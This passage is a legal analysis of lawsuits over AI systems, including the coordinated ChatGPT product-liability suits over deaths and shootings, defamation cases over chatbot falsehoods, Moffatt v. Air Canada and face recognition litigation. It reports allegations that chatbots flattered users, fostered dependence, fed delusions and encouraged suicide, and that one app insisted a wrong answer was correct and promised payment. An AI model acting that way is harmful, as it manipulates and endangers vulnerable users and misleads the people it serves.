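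By then plaintiffs had filed seven more suits, and their lawyers asked for one judge to manage all eight. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains their request and the order of 3 February 2026 that granted it. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases, because four more had been filed before the hearing, and recommended that they be heard in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines, who had filed first and had the most to lose from waiting for the other plaintiffs, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, Suzanne Adams.

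The lawyers alleged in the request that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, citing its memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrored the user's emotions, prompts to keep the conversation going, and availability at all hours. They described the suits as a new kind of mass injury litigation with little guidance from appeal courts, and expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each.

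Murphy's order put further disputes over whether the complaints stated valid claims on hold until a coordination judge took over, which postponed the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. No court appears to have ruled on that question since. Meanwhile, the number of coordinated suits has grown quickly. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 on 1 December. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four filed on a single day in October, the same day that eight state attorneys general filed their own consumer protection suits. Besides product and negligence claims, private plaintiffs now also allege manslaughter, invasion of privacy, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026).

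The ruling will matter more than the one in *Garcia* because one judge will in effect decide whether strict liability is available in all the coordinated cases. The First Appellate District, a California appeal court, would review that decision. If the judge follows Kuhl, all the strict liability claims will fail and the families will continue with their negligence claims.

A federal judge could rule before the state court does. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, both claiming strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to wait for the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused in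 April because he doubted that a decision about her death would resolve the questions about her son's.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

Adams never chose to use ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs have sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft over what they call a defective product, which they say directed her son's delusions at her. Product liability law fits a victim in her position because manufacturers have long owed a duty of safety to people other than their customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in a case about a Caterpillar machine.

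In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and a later suit in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product. If ChatGPT is not a product, strict liability does not apply, and if OpenAI owed no duty over a user's crime, it is not liable for negligence either.

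Seven families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026 over a school shooting there two months earlier. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). They claim that this was negligent, and that ChatGPT was a defective product because, they say, it neither challenged the shooter nor pointed her towards real-world help. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports the allegation as a decision not to warn the police, which is a stronger charge than an oversight.

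If the families can prove that the flag existed, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. They would still have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime, even when they could easily do so, unless a special relationship creates that duty. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Like a therapist, a chatbot company hears confidences, but it has hundreds of millions of users, no professional licence, and often no named target to warn. The court may also have to decide whether California or British Columbia law applies.

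The Florida suit has a different basis for a duty. Under Florida law, a person who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others must act to reduce that risk if they can control it. Conway used that rule in *Garcia* to find that the defendants owed Setzer a duty, because Garcia had alleged in detail that they knew the dangers when they released the app. The rule protects "others", not only customers, so a shooting victim can invoke it. But Setzer was harmed through his own use of the product, while in a shooting a criminal's decision comes between the release of ChatGPT and the injury. OpenAI will argue that nobody could foresee that particular decision when releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

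A third-party victim can also sue before serious injury or death occurs. In April 2026 a woman in San Francisco sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Although the order restricted a user, OpenAI was the defendant and had to carry it out. The order also shows that the company can sometimes control the risk that a known user poses, which is part of what a Florida claimant must prove.

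### Negligence as the fallback, and proof of cause

Nearly all of these suits plead negligence as well as strict liability, because a negligence claim can succeed even if the court finds that no product was involved. Kuhl held that the platforms in her cases were not products, and the claimants still won $6 million. Negligence claimants have to prove carelessness, however, so evidence of rushed safety testing matters more than it would under strict liability.

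Neither theory removes the need to prove cause, and what the claimant has to prove varies with the claim.

| Claim | Who it leads to | What the claimant must show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | The company that made or sold the chatbot, or made a defective component | The particular defect led to the injury |
| Failure to warn | The same companies | Someone would have seen the warning and acted on it |
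| Negligent design | Any company whose careless design created a foreseeable risk | More careful design would probably have prevented the injury |
| Failure to report a dangerous user | The company that had the information | A report would have led somebody to step in before the attack |
| Aiding and abetting | A supplier or partner that knew of the wrong | Its help was a substantial factor in the wrong |

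In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI disputes the first three at once. If Adam was already at grave risk before he opened ChatGPT, a jury may decide that no different design would have saved him. His parents can reply that California law requires only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause, and that a company that expects vulnerable users has little ground to object that one of them was vulnerable. ChatGPT's 100 or so referrals to help are evidence for both sides. They suggest that it tried to steer Adam elsewhere, but also that it detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

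A failure-to-warn claim is harder to win than it looks. In Florida it fails if the injured person never read the warnings supplied or already knew the risk. Garcia got past a motion to dismiss by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. Conway did not require her to plead that she habitually heeded warnings, though the defence could have asked about that at trial.

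Proving cause is unpleasant for claimants because it opens up the injured person's whole life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, before the next round of social media trials in California, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. The companies want jurors to hear about it because it offers another explanation for the harm. In a death case, the person who could best rebut such an explanation cannot testify.

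The chain of causation is longer in the shooting suits. The Tumbler Ridge families must show that OpenAI should have reported the account, that the police would have acted on the report, and that acting would have stopped the shooting. Even if each step is likely, all three together may not be. If a jury put the chance of each at 80 per cent, the combined chance would be about 51 per cent, barely over the "more likely than not" standard. Their product claim depends less on how the police would have responded, but the families must show that a challenge from ChatGPT would have changed the mind of someone planning a massacre.

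### Whether a design claim is really about speech

The most serious objection to this approach is that "design" has become a label for words that a court could not otherwise punish. The objection is strongest when the chatbot suits are compared with *Lemmon*, where the parents' complaint said that the post harmed nobody and the danger was the speeding. In the chatbot suits, the injury comes from reading the chatbot's words. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. That is a complaint about an idea, and no court would call a philosophy book defective if Mathias had found the same idea there.

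The objection also has a technical side. Snapchat could remove its speed filter without changing anyone's messages, but a language model's design consists largely of its tendency to produce some sentences and not others, so requiring a less flattering chatbot means requiring different sentences. Conway treated a complaint about words as one about design because, in her view, the conversations could not have happened without the defects. But design is a but-for cause of everything a chatbot writes, just as publishing is a but-for cause of everything that happens on Snapchat. Wardlaw refused to treat a design claim as a publishing claim on that kind of reasoning, and a consistent judge should be equally reluctant to use it to treat a speech claim as a design claim.

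Claimants have a good answer to a free-speech defence for some of the defects they allege. Checking ages, alerting a parent, ending a session after repeated signs of crisis, or sending a flagged account to a human reviewer would not require the company to favour any message or change its chatbot's views on philosophy. The failure to report alleged in the Tumbler Ridge suits is even further from speech, because the families object that the company did not alert the police.

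Plaintiffs can also argue that the law already holds people responsible for some uses of words. A doctor whose careless advice injures a patient pays damages, even though the advice was only words. Bowen Wan's parents make this argument when they allege, as Law360 reports, that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. The claims for aiding suicide are similar because they treat certain words as part of a crime, but they are riskier. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down on free speech grounds a ban on encouraging suicide, though it upheld the ban on assisting suicide.

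The reply that a chatbot's output is not speech because no human chose it seems weaker than either of these. Conway herself accepted that users have a right to receive speech, and a reader's interest in an answer does not obviously depend on who or what wrote it. A court could agree that the output is protected and still hold a company liable for having no age check.

The First Amendment objection is therefore strong against claims about flattery, human mannerisms and gloomy philosophy, and weak against claims about missing safeguards around the conversation. Claimants would be safest from it if they relied only on the missing safeguards, but those are often the hardest defects to connect to the death. Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over when Setzer used it at 14, and an age check that enforced the rating would have let him in. So Garcia would have had to show that the company should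 have set a higher limit or given a 14-year-old a different version of the app. A different version could have helped him mainly by talking to him differently.

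## Suing over a false statement

Age checks and crisis alerts don't help someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot's answer was untrue. Older law on false statements fits better. A person whom the statement is about can sue for defamation, or in Europe can complain that a company processes inaccurate personal data. A person who read the statement and reasonably relied on it can sue for misrepresentation if that caused them a loss. Defamation and data claims usually lead to the company that runs the chatbot, while misrepresentation can lead to an ordinary business that put a chatbot on its website.

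### The journalist who doubted ChatGPT

On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint in a lawsuit and asked for a summary. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, the summary wrongly said the suit involved embezzlement allegations against Mark Walters, a gun rights advocate and nationally syndicated US radio host. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon discovered the error and published nothing, so Walters could sue only OpenAI. If Riehl had printed the summary, he would have been a publisher too, and a jury can judge a journalist's carelessness more easily than a model developer's.

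A January 2025 filing with the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) in Georgia records that OpenAI moved to dismiss three times and that the court denied the last motion in January 2024. The case therefore went to discovery. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason decided it on the evidence, granting OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient to end the case.

Her first ground was that the summary had no defamatory meaning in context. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, and he had the text of the real complaint. According to the order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes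 gives inaccurate information. Cason also considered whether Riehl believed the summary, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters failed to show that he did.

The second ground was fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI met this test because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that ChatGPT makes things up. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular summary would probably be false. She also found that Walters had not proved ordinary carelessness, because he offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done.

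Her third ground was damages. Walters accepted that he had lost nothing, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the ruling as rejecting automatic liability for whatever a model hallucinates, and as implying that a company cannot have actual malice if it has taken steps against hallucination. That implication would be hard to defend where someone has told the company about a specific falsehood and the chatbot keeps producing it. The reasonable-reader ground also needs careful limits. If a standing warning were always enough, nobody could sue over anything a chatbot wrote, even though companies offer these products as sources of information. The law professor Eugene Volokh had argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that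 a general disclaimer should not give that much protection. Cason did not have to hold that a warning is always enough, because Riehl had the real document in front of him and so knew much more than an ordinary user would.

### What notice changes

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI litigation, lists the case as settled on 8 August 2025. Meta agreed to take him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, and no judge ruled on whether Meta was liable.

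In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs from its AI tools. Four repeated the Capitol story. Others invented rape accusations, a criminal record and an ex-wife. All 22 outputs date from 2025, after Google had merged its earlier chatbot, Bard, into Gemini in February 2024, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as being about Bard.

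Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the outputs, had not shown actual malice, and had not properly alleged damage. It did not rely on Section 230. Google assumed, for the purposes of the motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams (2026) took no position on that question in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

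The dates in the complaint help Starbuck show fault. He had complained about Bard on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee had written to him that she had tried to help, without success, and had resigned. He then wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He sues only over outputs from 14 August onwards. Every statement in the case therefore came after Google had received a complaint from him, evidence that Walters lacked.

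Notice matters because actual malice concerns what the defendant knew when it published. A developer knows that its model makes mistakes, but not necessarily that a particular sentence is false. A letter identifying the sentence as false gives the developer that knowledge. A newspaper usually receives such a letter after the article has been published, but a chatbot can repeat the falsehood to the next user, and each new answer is then arguably a publication by a company that knows the statement is false.

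Starbuck must still prove that his letters, which Adams had not seen, identified the falsehoods that later recurred. He must also prove that the people responsible for the publication knew of the falsehoods, because American courts do not treat a company as having a mind of its own. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not count as a letter to its engineers. Adams would not assume, before discovery, that the legal department had no part in policing the outputs.

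Another difficulty is what a company can do once it knows about a false statement. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to do so. A company can at least block a name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been convicted of bribery. Volokh had proposed that a company that receives a specific complaint should have a duty to take reasonable steps to block the falsehood. But a crude filter also removes true information, and the public has a stronger interest in true information about an activist like Starbuck than about a private person.

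Starbuck's evidence on who received the outputs is much weaker than his evidence on notice. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but that figure comes from Google's AI, as does the allegation that Google engineered its AI to harm him. Adams accepted both as possible, which is all Delaware requires at this stage; federal courts ask whether a claim is plausible. But chatbots do not normally have access to other users' conversations, and one that invents criminal records is not a reliable source on its maker's motives. Two people who asked Starbuck about the accusations in person are better evidence, but his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying them and taking their testimony would probably be a problem.

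Adams held that *Walters* did not help Google at this stage, because Cason had ruled after discovery and had unrebutted expert evidence on the warnings. Adams did not know which disclaimers Google had shown to which users, so she left their effect for later. Delaware also requires proof only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it, so Riehl's private doubts might not have mattered there.

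### A solar company's lost contracts

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can point to people who read the false statement and to losses. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports Wolf River's allegation that former customers had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. In March 2025 the company sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine places above its links.

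If customers testify that they read the overview, believed it and cancelled, Google will find it hard to argue that no reasonable reader could take the text as fact. People searching for a contractor are also more typical users than a journalist who has the court papers at hand.

Google tried to move the case to federal court, where companies expect judges to be more willing to dismiss, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A defendant generally has 30 days to do this after learning that the case qualifies. Wolf River served its complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter that put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million, and Google did not file until June. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the letter had put Google on notice and sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports. Given the Delaware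 ruling, the choice of court seems to matter almost as much as the choice of claim.

Private individuals in the United States generally need to prove only carelessness, but Wolf River may face a harder test. In *Jadwin* (1985), Minnesota's Supreme Court required companies suing the media to prove actual malice where the subject is of legitimate public interest. A supposed fraud case against a contractor would probably qualify, so the dispute may be over whether Google counts as media when its software writes a summary. If it does, Wolf River will need evidence that Google knew about the error and left it in place.

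The company's lawyers have a partial answer to this. Besides three versions of defamation, they pleaded Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which lets a judge prohibit false statements that disparage a business without proof of intent to deceive. That claim leads to the same defendant with a lower fault standard, but the usual remedy is an order to stop, which would not replace the lost contracts. (In another American suit over search output, *Battle v. Microsoft*, the judge sent the dispute to arbitration.)

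### German orders against xAI and Google

In Germany a person or company can get an order against a false statement without proving fault. Anyone who causes an unlawful interference with another's rights must stop it, even if they took every care. Fault matters if the claimant wants damages. German cases over AI output have therefore mostly avoided the question of fault, which dominates *Walters* and *Starbuck*, and the parties argue instead over whether the statement is attributable to the company.

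On 6 August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg 2025). *LG Hamburg*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, identifies xAI as the defendant. The judges held that the company had adopted Grok's posts as its own by presenting them on its account. They also thought users would give the posts particular weight because Grok described its answers as fact-based. xAI offered no evidence that the statement was true, so the order gives limited guidance on how a court would rule after a full defence.

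Google did put up a full defence in Munich. A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries complained about AI Overviews that appeared when users searched for the publisher's shop together with the German word for a scam, a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview confused the publisher with other companies, began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. In May 2026 the court granted most of the order the companies wanted and treated the overviews as Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026).

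The Munich judges found that a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not protect Google. Under that decision, a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because it cannot check the whole internet. The judges found the overview different because the AI had written its own text, with its own headings and advice. No linked page connected the publisher with the dubious company, and the first source on the list did not mention the publisher at all. Google could check an overview against the pages it drew on without contacting anyone. People can also use a search engine without overviews.

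Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that being able to disprove a statement with further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without opening the paper. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Their reasoning is nearly the opposite of Cason's on warnings, though the overviews, unlike Riehl's ChatGPT session, contained no hint that they might be unreliable.

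The court also reasoned that an order against the websites behind the overview would have been useless, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious falsehood would have had nobody to sue. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment because it explains why the AI company should be responsible for what its system adds, but not for everything on the web.

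The Munich court considered notice only as a fallback. The judges thought that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had not compared the overview with its sources. By the time of the hearing, a new overview warned users against confusing the publisher with the dubious company, which suggests that a correction was possible. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the finding that the text was Google's own. The trade magazine Security Management reports that Google will appeal, and that the court denied the overviews free speech protection because an algorithm produced them.

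Vetrugno (2026), in the Oxford law blog post *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as highly unusual. Four days later, a Berlin court came close to contradicting that theory when it rejected a perfume distributor's trademark and unfair competition claims against Google (LG Berlin II, 2026). The distributor had complained that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that an attentive user sees these features as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. In their view, Google had no decisive influence on the text's content.

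Grünecker prefers the Berlin view as closer to how AI search works and to the traditional European distinction between those who supply content and those who pass it on. Much of the difference in outcome comes from the claims, though the two courts also disagree about what users think and how much Google controls. A trademark claim requires the defendant to use the mark in its own commercial communication, and a business that only makes it technically possible for others to advertise does not use the mark in this way. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor do not compete. The Berlin overviews also passed on comparisons that the sellers of imitations had published, so the distributor could still sue those sellers. The distributor had also told the court that it was not complaining of any failure to act after notice.

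### When a customer relies on the answer

The best-known case about a chatbot's false answer was against an airline and involved no AI company. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

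Moffatt's claim was negligent misrepresentation. In Canada, this claim requires a relationship close enough to create a duty of care, an untrue statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and resulting loss. Air Canada owed him this duty because it was selling him the flight. He did not sue a software supplier, which would have had no dealings with him.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The link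 to the correct policy therefore did not excuse the airline. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision binds no other court. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was, and in 2022 it may well not have been a language model. The type of system makes little difference to the reasoning, since Rivers would have reached the same result if an ordinary web page had shown a wrong price. The case is a strong precedent only for claims against businesses that give wrong answers about their own services.

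A user who relies on a general-purpose assistant is in a weaker position. In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, a man surnamed Liang asked an AI app about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app replied that the information was correct, offered him 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the app's provider there for 9,999 yuan.

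The court rejected his claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the provider had not authorised it to make one. Rivers also reasoned from the premise that a chatbot is not a legal person, and concluded that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answer. The cases differ because Air Canada used its chatbot to inform customers about its own fares, while nobody could reasonably think that the Chinese provider had decided to pay 100,000 yuan if its chatbot was wrong about the location of a campus.

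The court classed the assistant as a service, so strict liability did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. American courts have not yet settled whether ChatGPT is a service. The court said that a provider must screen out content the law prohibits, but that for ordinary inaccuracy it must take reasonable steps and warn users clearly. This provider had done both. Liang had also not shown that the answer caused him any real loss, so his claim might well have failed under strict liability too.

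### Inaccurate personal data

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. A defamation claim would have been difficult in the United States, because the statement must be published to a third party and Holmen was the only person known to have seen it.

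Data protection law has no such requirement. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. Italy's regulator had already fined OpenAI over ChatGPT in 2024. The complaint targets the developer, OpenAI, because it decides how ChatGPT processes data about people. An airline that put a chatbot on its website could be a target only for the data it had chosen to process.

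noyb also chose between companies in the same group. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary for its European users, and a complaint against that company would normally go to the Irish regulator. noyb directed its complaint against the American company, arguing that this company makes the decisions about the model, in the hope that the Norwegian authority would handle the case itself.

OpenAI's strongest argument is probably that a chatbot's answer is a prediction of likely text, which users know may be wrong. noyb replied that a small disclaimer does not remove the duty to be accurate. European regulators have long treated false information about an identifiable person as personal data, which supports noyb. Correction is a harder issue. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave the false answer, but noyb argued that the data might remain in the model. In an earlier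 noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could block data but not correct them. A regulator would have to decide whether blocking counts as a reasonable step.

Fault matters less under the GDPR than in defamation. An authority can order a correction without finding fault, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a fine requires at least negligence. Companies also can't bring this claim. In the Munich case, Google argued that the GDPR protects only natural persons, and the judges agreed, so the publisher had to rely on German civil law. A European company in Wolf River's position would also have to rely on national civil law.

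| Claim and case | Defendant | Fault standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation: *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | OpenAI, which developed and ran the chatbot | Actual malice for a public figure; the judge found no proof of carelessness either | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Defamation: *Starbuck v. Meta*, Delaware | Meta, which developed and ran the chatbot | Actual malice, if he is a public figure | Settled, August 2025 |
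| Defamation: *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Google, which developed and ran the AI tools | Actual malice | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Defamation and deceptive trade practices: Wolf River, Minnesota | Google, as provider of the search summary | Carelessness or actual malice for defamation; no intent needed for an order to stop | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Violation of an association's reputation: Campact, Hamburg | xAI, as operator of the Grok account | None for an order to stop | Order granted, September 2025 |
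| Violation of a company's reputation: publisher, Munich | Google, as author of the overview | None for an order to stop | Order mostly granted, May 2026 |
| Trademark and unfair competition: perfume distributor, Berlin | Google, as provider of the search summary | None for an order to stop, but Google must itself have used the mark or promoted competing sales | Claims rejected, June 2026 |
| Negligent misrepresentation: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia | Air Canada, the deployer | Carelessness | C$812.02 for the customer, February 2024 |
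| Liability for a false answer: Liang, Hangzhou | The provider of the AI app | Fault, because the court saw a service and not a product | Claim rejected |
| Inaccurate personal data: Holmen, Norway | OpenAI, as controller | None for a correction; at least negligence for a fine | Complaint filed, March 2025 |

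## Suing over personal data

Holmen could complain because ChatGPT got its facts wrong, but most claims over personal data don't depend on an error. The claimant must show that a company or public body collected, kept, used or passed on information about people without a legal right to do so. The defendant is whoever handled the data, and may have little connection to the party that used it to make a damaging decision. In face recognition cases, brought under several bodies of law, claimants sued the vendor in Illinois but the police in Cardiff and Detroit.

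### Face recognition in Illinois, Cardiff and Detroit

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. People across the United States sued after The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Most could not know whether anyone had searched for them.

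Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to tell people and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue over a violation without showing any further injury. The act exempts state and local government agencies, so nobody can use it to sue an Illinois police force for searching Clearview's database.

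The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois court and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent order barring it from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois act, and its only customers now are government agencies and their contractors. It also agreed not to sell access to the Illinois police for five years, so by suing the supplier the ACLU restricted police forces that the act does not cover.

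A separate class action combined eleven suits in a Chicago federal court. The defendants included Clearview's founders, its general counsel and one of its customers, the department store Macy's. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the parties agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company, about $51.75 million based on a January 2024 valuation. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and every other class member would get one.

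In July, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, threw out the approval of this settlement in *In re Clearview AI* (2026). Judge David Hamilton, writing for the court, objected that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. He did not object in principle to paying people with a stake in the company, or to a deal without a new order against Clearview. He also thought the ranking was probably right. The Illinois claim was the strongest, because the other states' claims rested on laws that did not specifically target biometric data. People in the rest of the country could seek money only through unjust enrichment, a claim that makes a defendant give up a gain it had no right to. Hamilton called that claim speculative, since Clearview had taken photographs that were already public.

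None of the eight original class representatives had accepted the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had variously proposed seeking only a court order against Clearview, suing it into bankruptcy, or pursuing its customers. The last proposal would have made the businesses that used Clearview's database the defendants instead of Clearview.

In Britain, Edward Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police. The force had scanned crowds with live face recognition in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arms fair in March 2018. Its software compared each face with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match. No officer stopped Bridges. He relied on the right to private life, data protection law, and the duty of public bodies to consider equality. The right to private life and the equality duty bind public authorities, which helps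 explain why he sued the force and not NEC, the Japanese company that made the software.

The Court of Appeal found for Bridges in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. In its data protection assessment, the force had wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe anyone's rights. It had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The judges accepted that NEC had commercial reasons for keeping its training data confidential, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty. They rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate.

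Bridges won a declaration and no damages. The ruling did not stop police from using live face recognition, and South Wales Police later resumed using it under revised policies. The force and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023, to test the software for bias. The case led to scrutiny of NEC's product, although NEC was never a defendant.

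In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over watches stolen from a shop in 2018 and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search on a blurry still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective, chiefly under the Fourth Amendment, which requires probable cause for an arrest. A claim against whoever held the photograph would not have addressed his complaint, which was about what officers did with a poor match.

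The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one, without independent evidence. The city must also train its officers and review earlier cases, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Although the terms bind only one city, they address the mistake that harmed Williams more directly than any of the Clearview orders do.

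### What a scan is worth in Illinois

The Illinois act allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company commits a new violation with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records, estimated that the ruling could cost it more than $17 billion.

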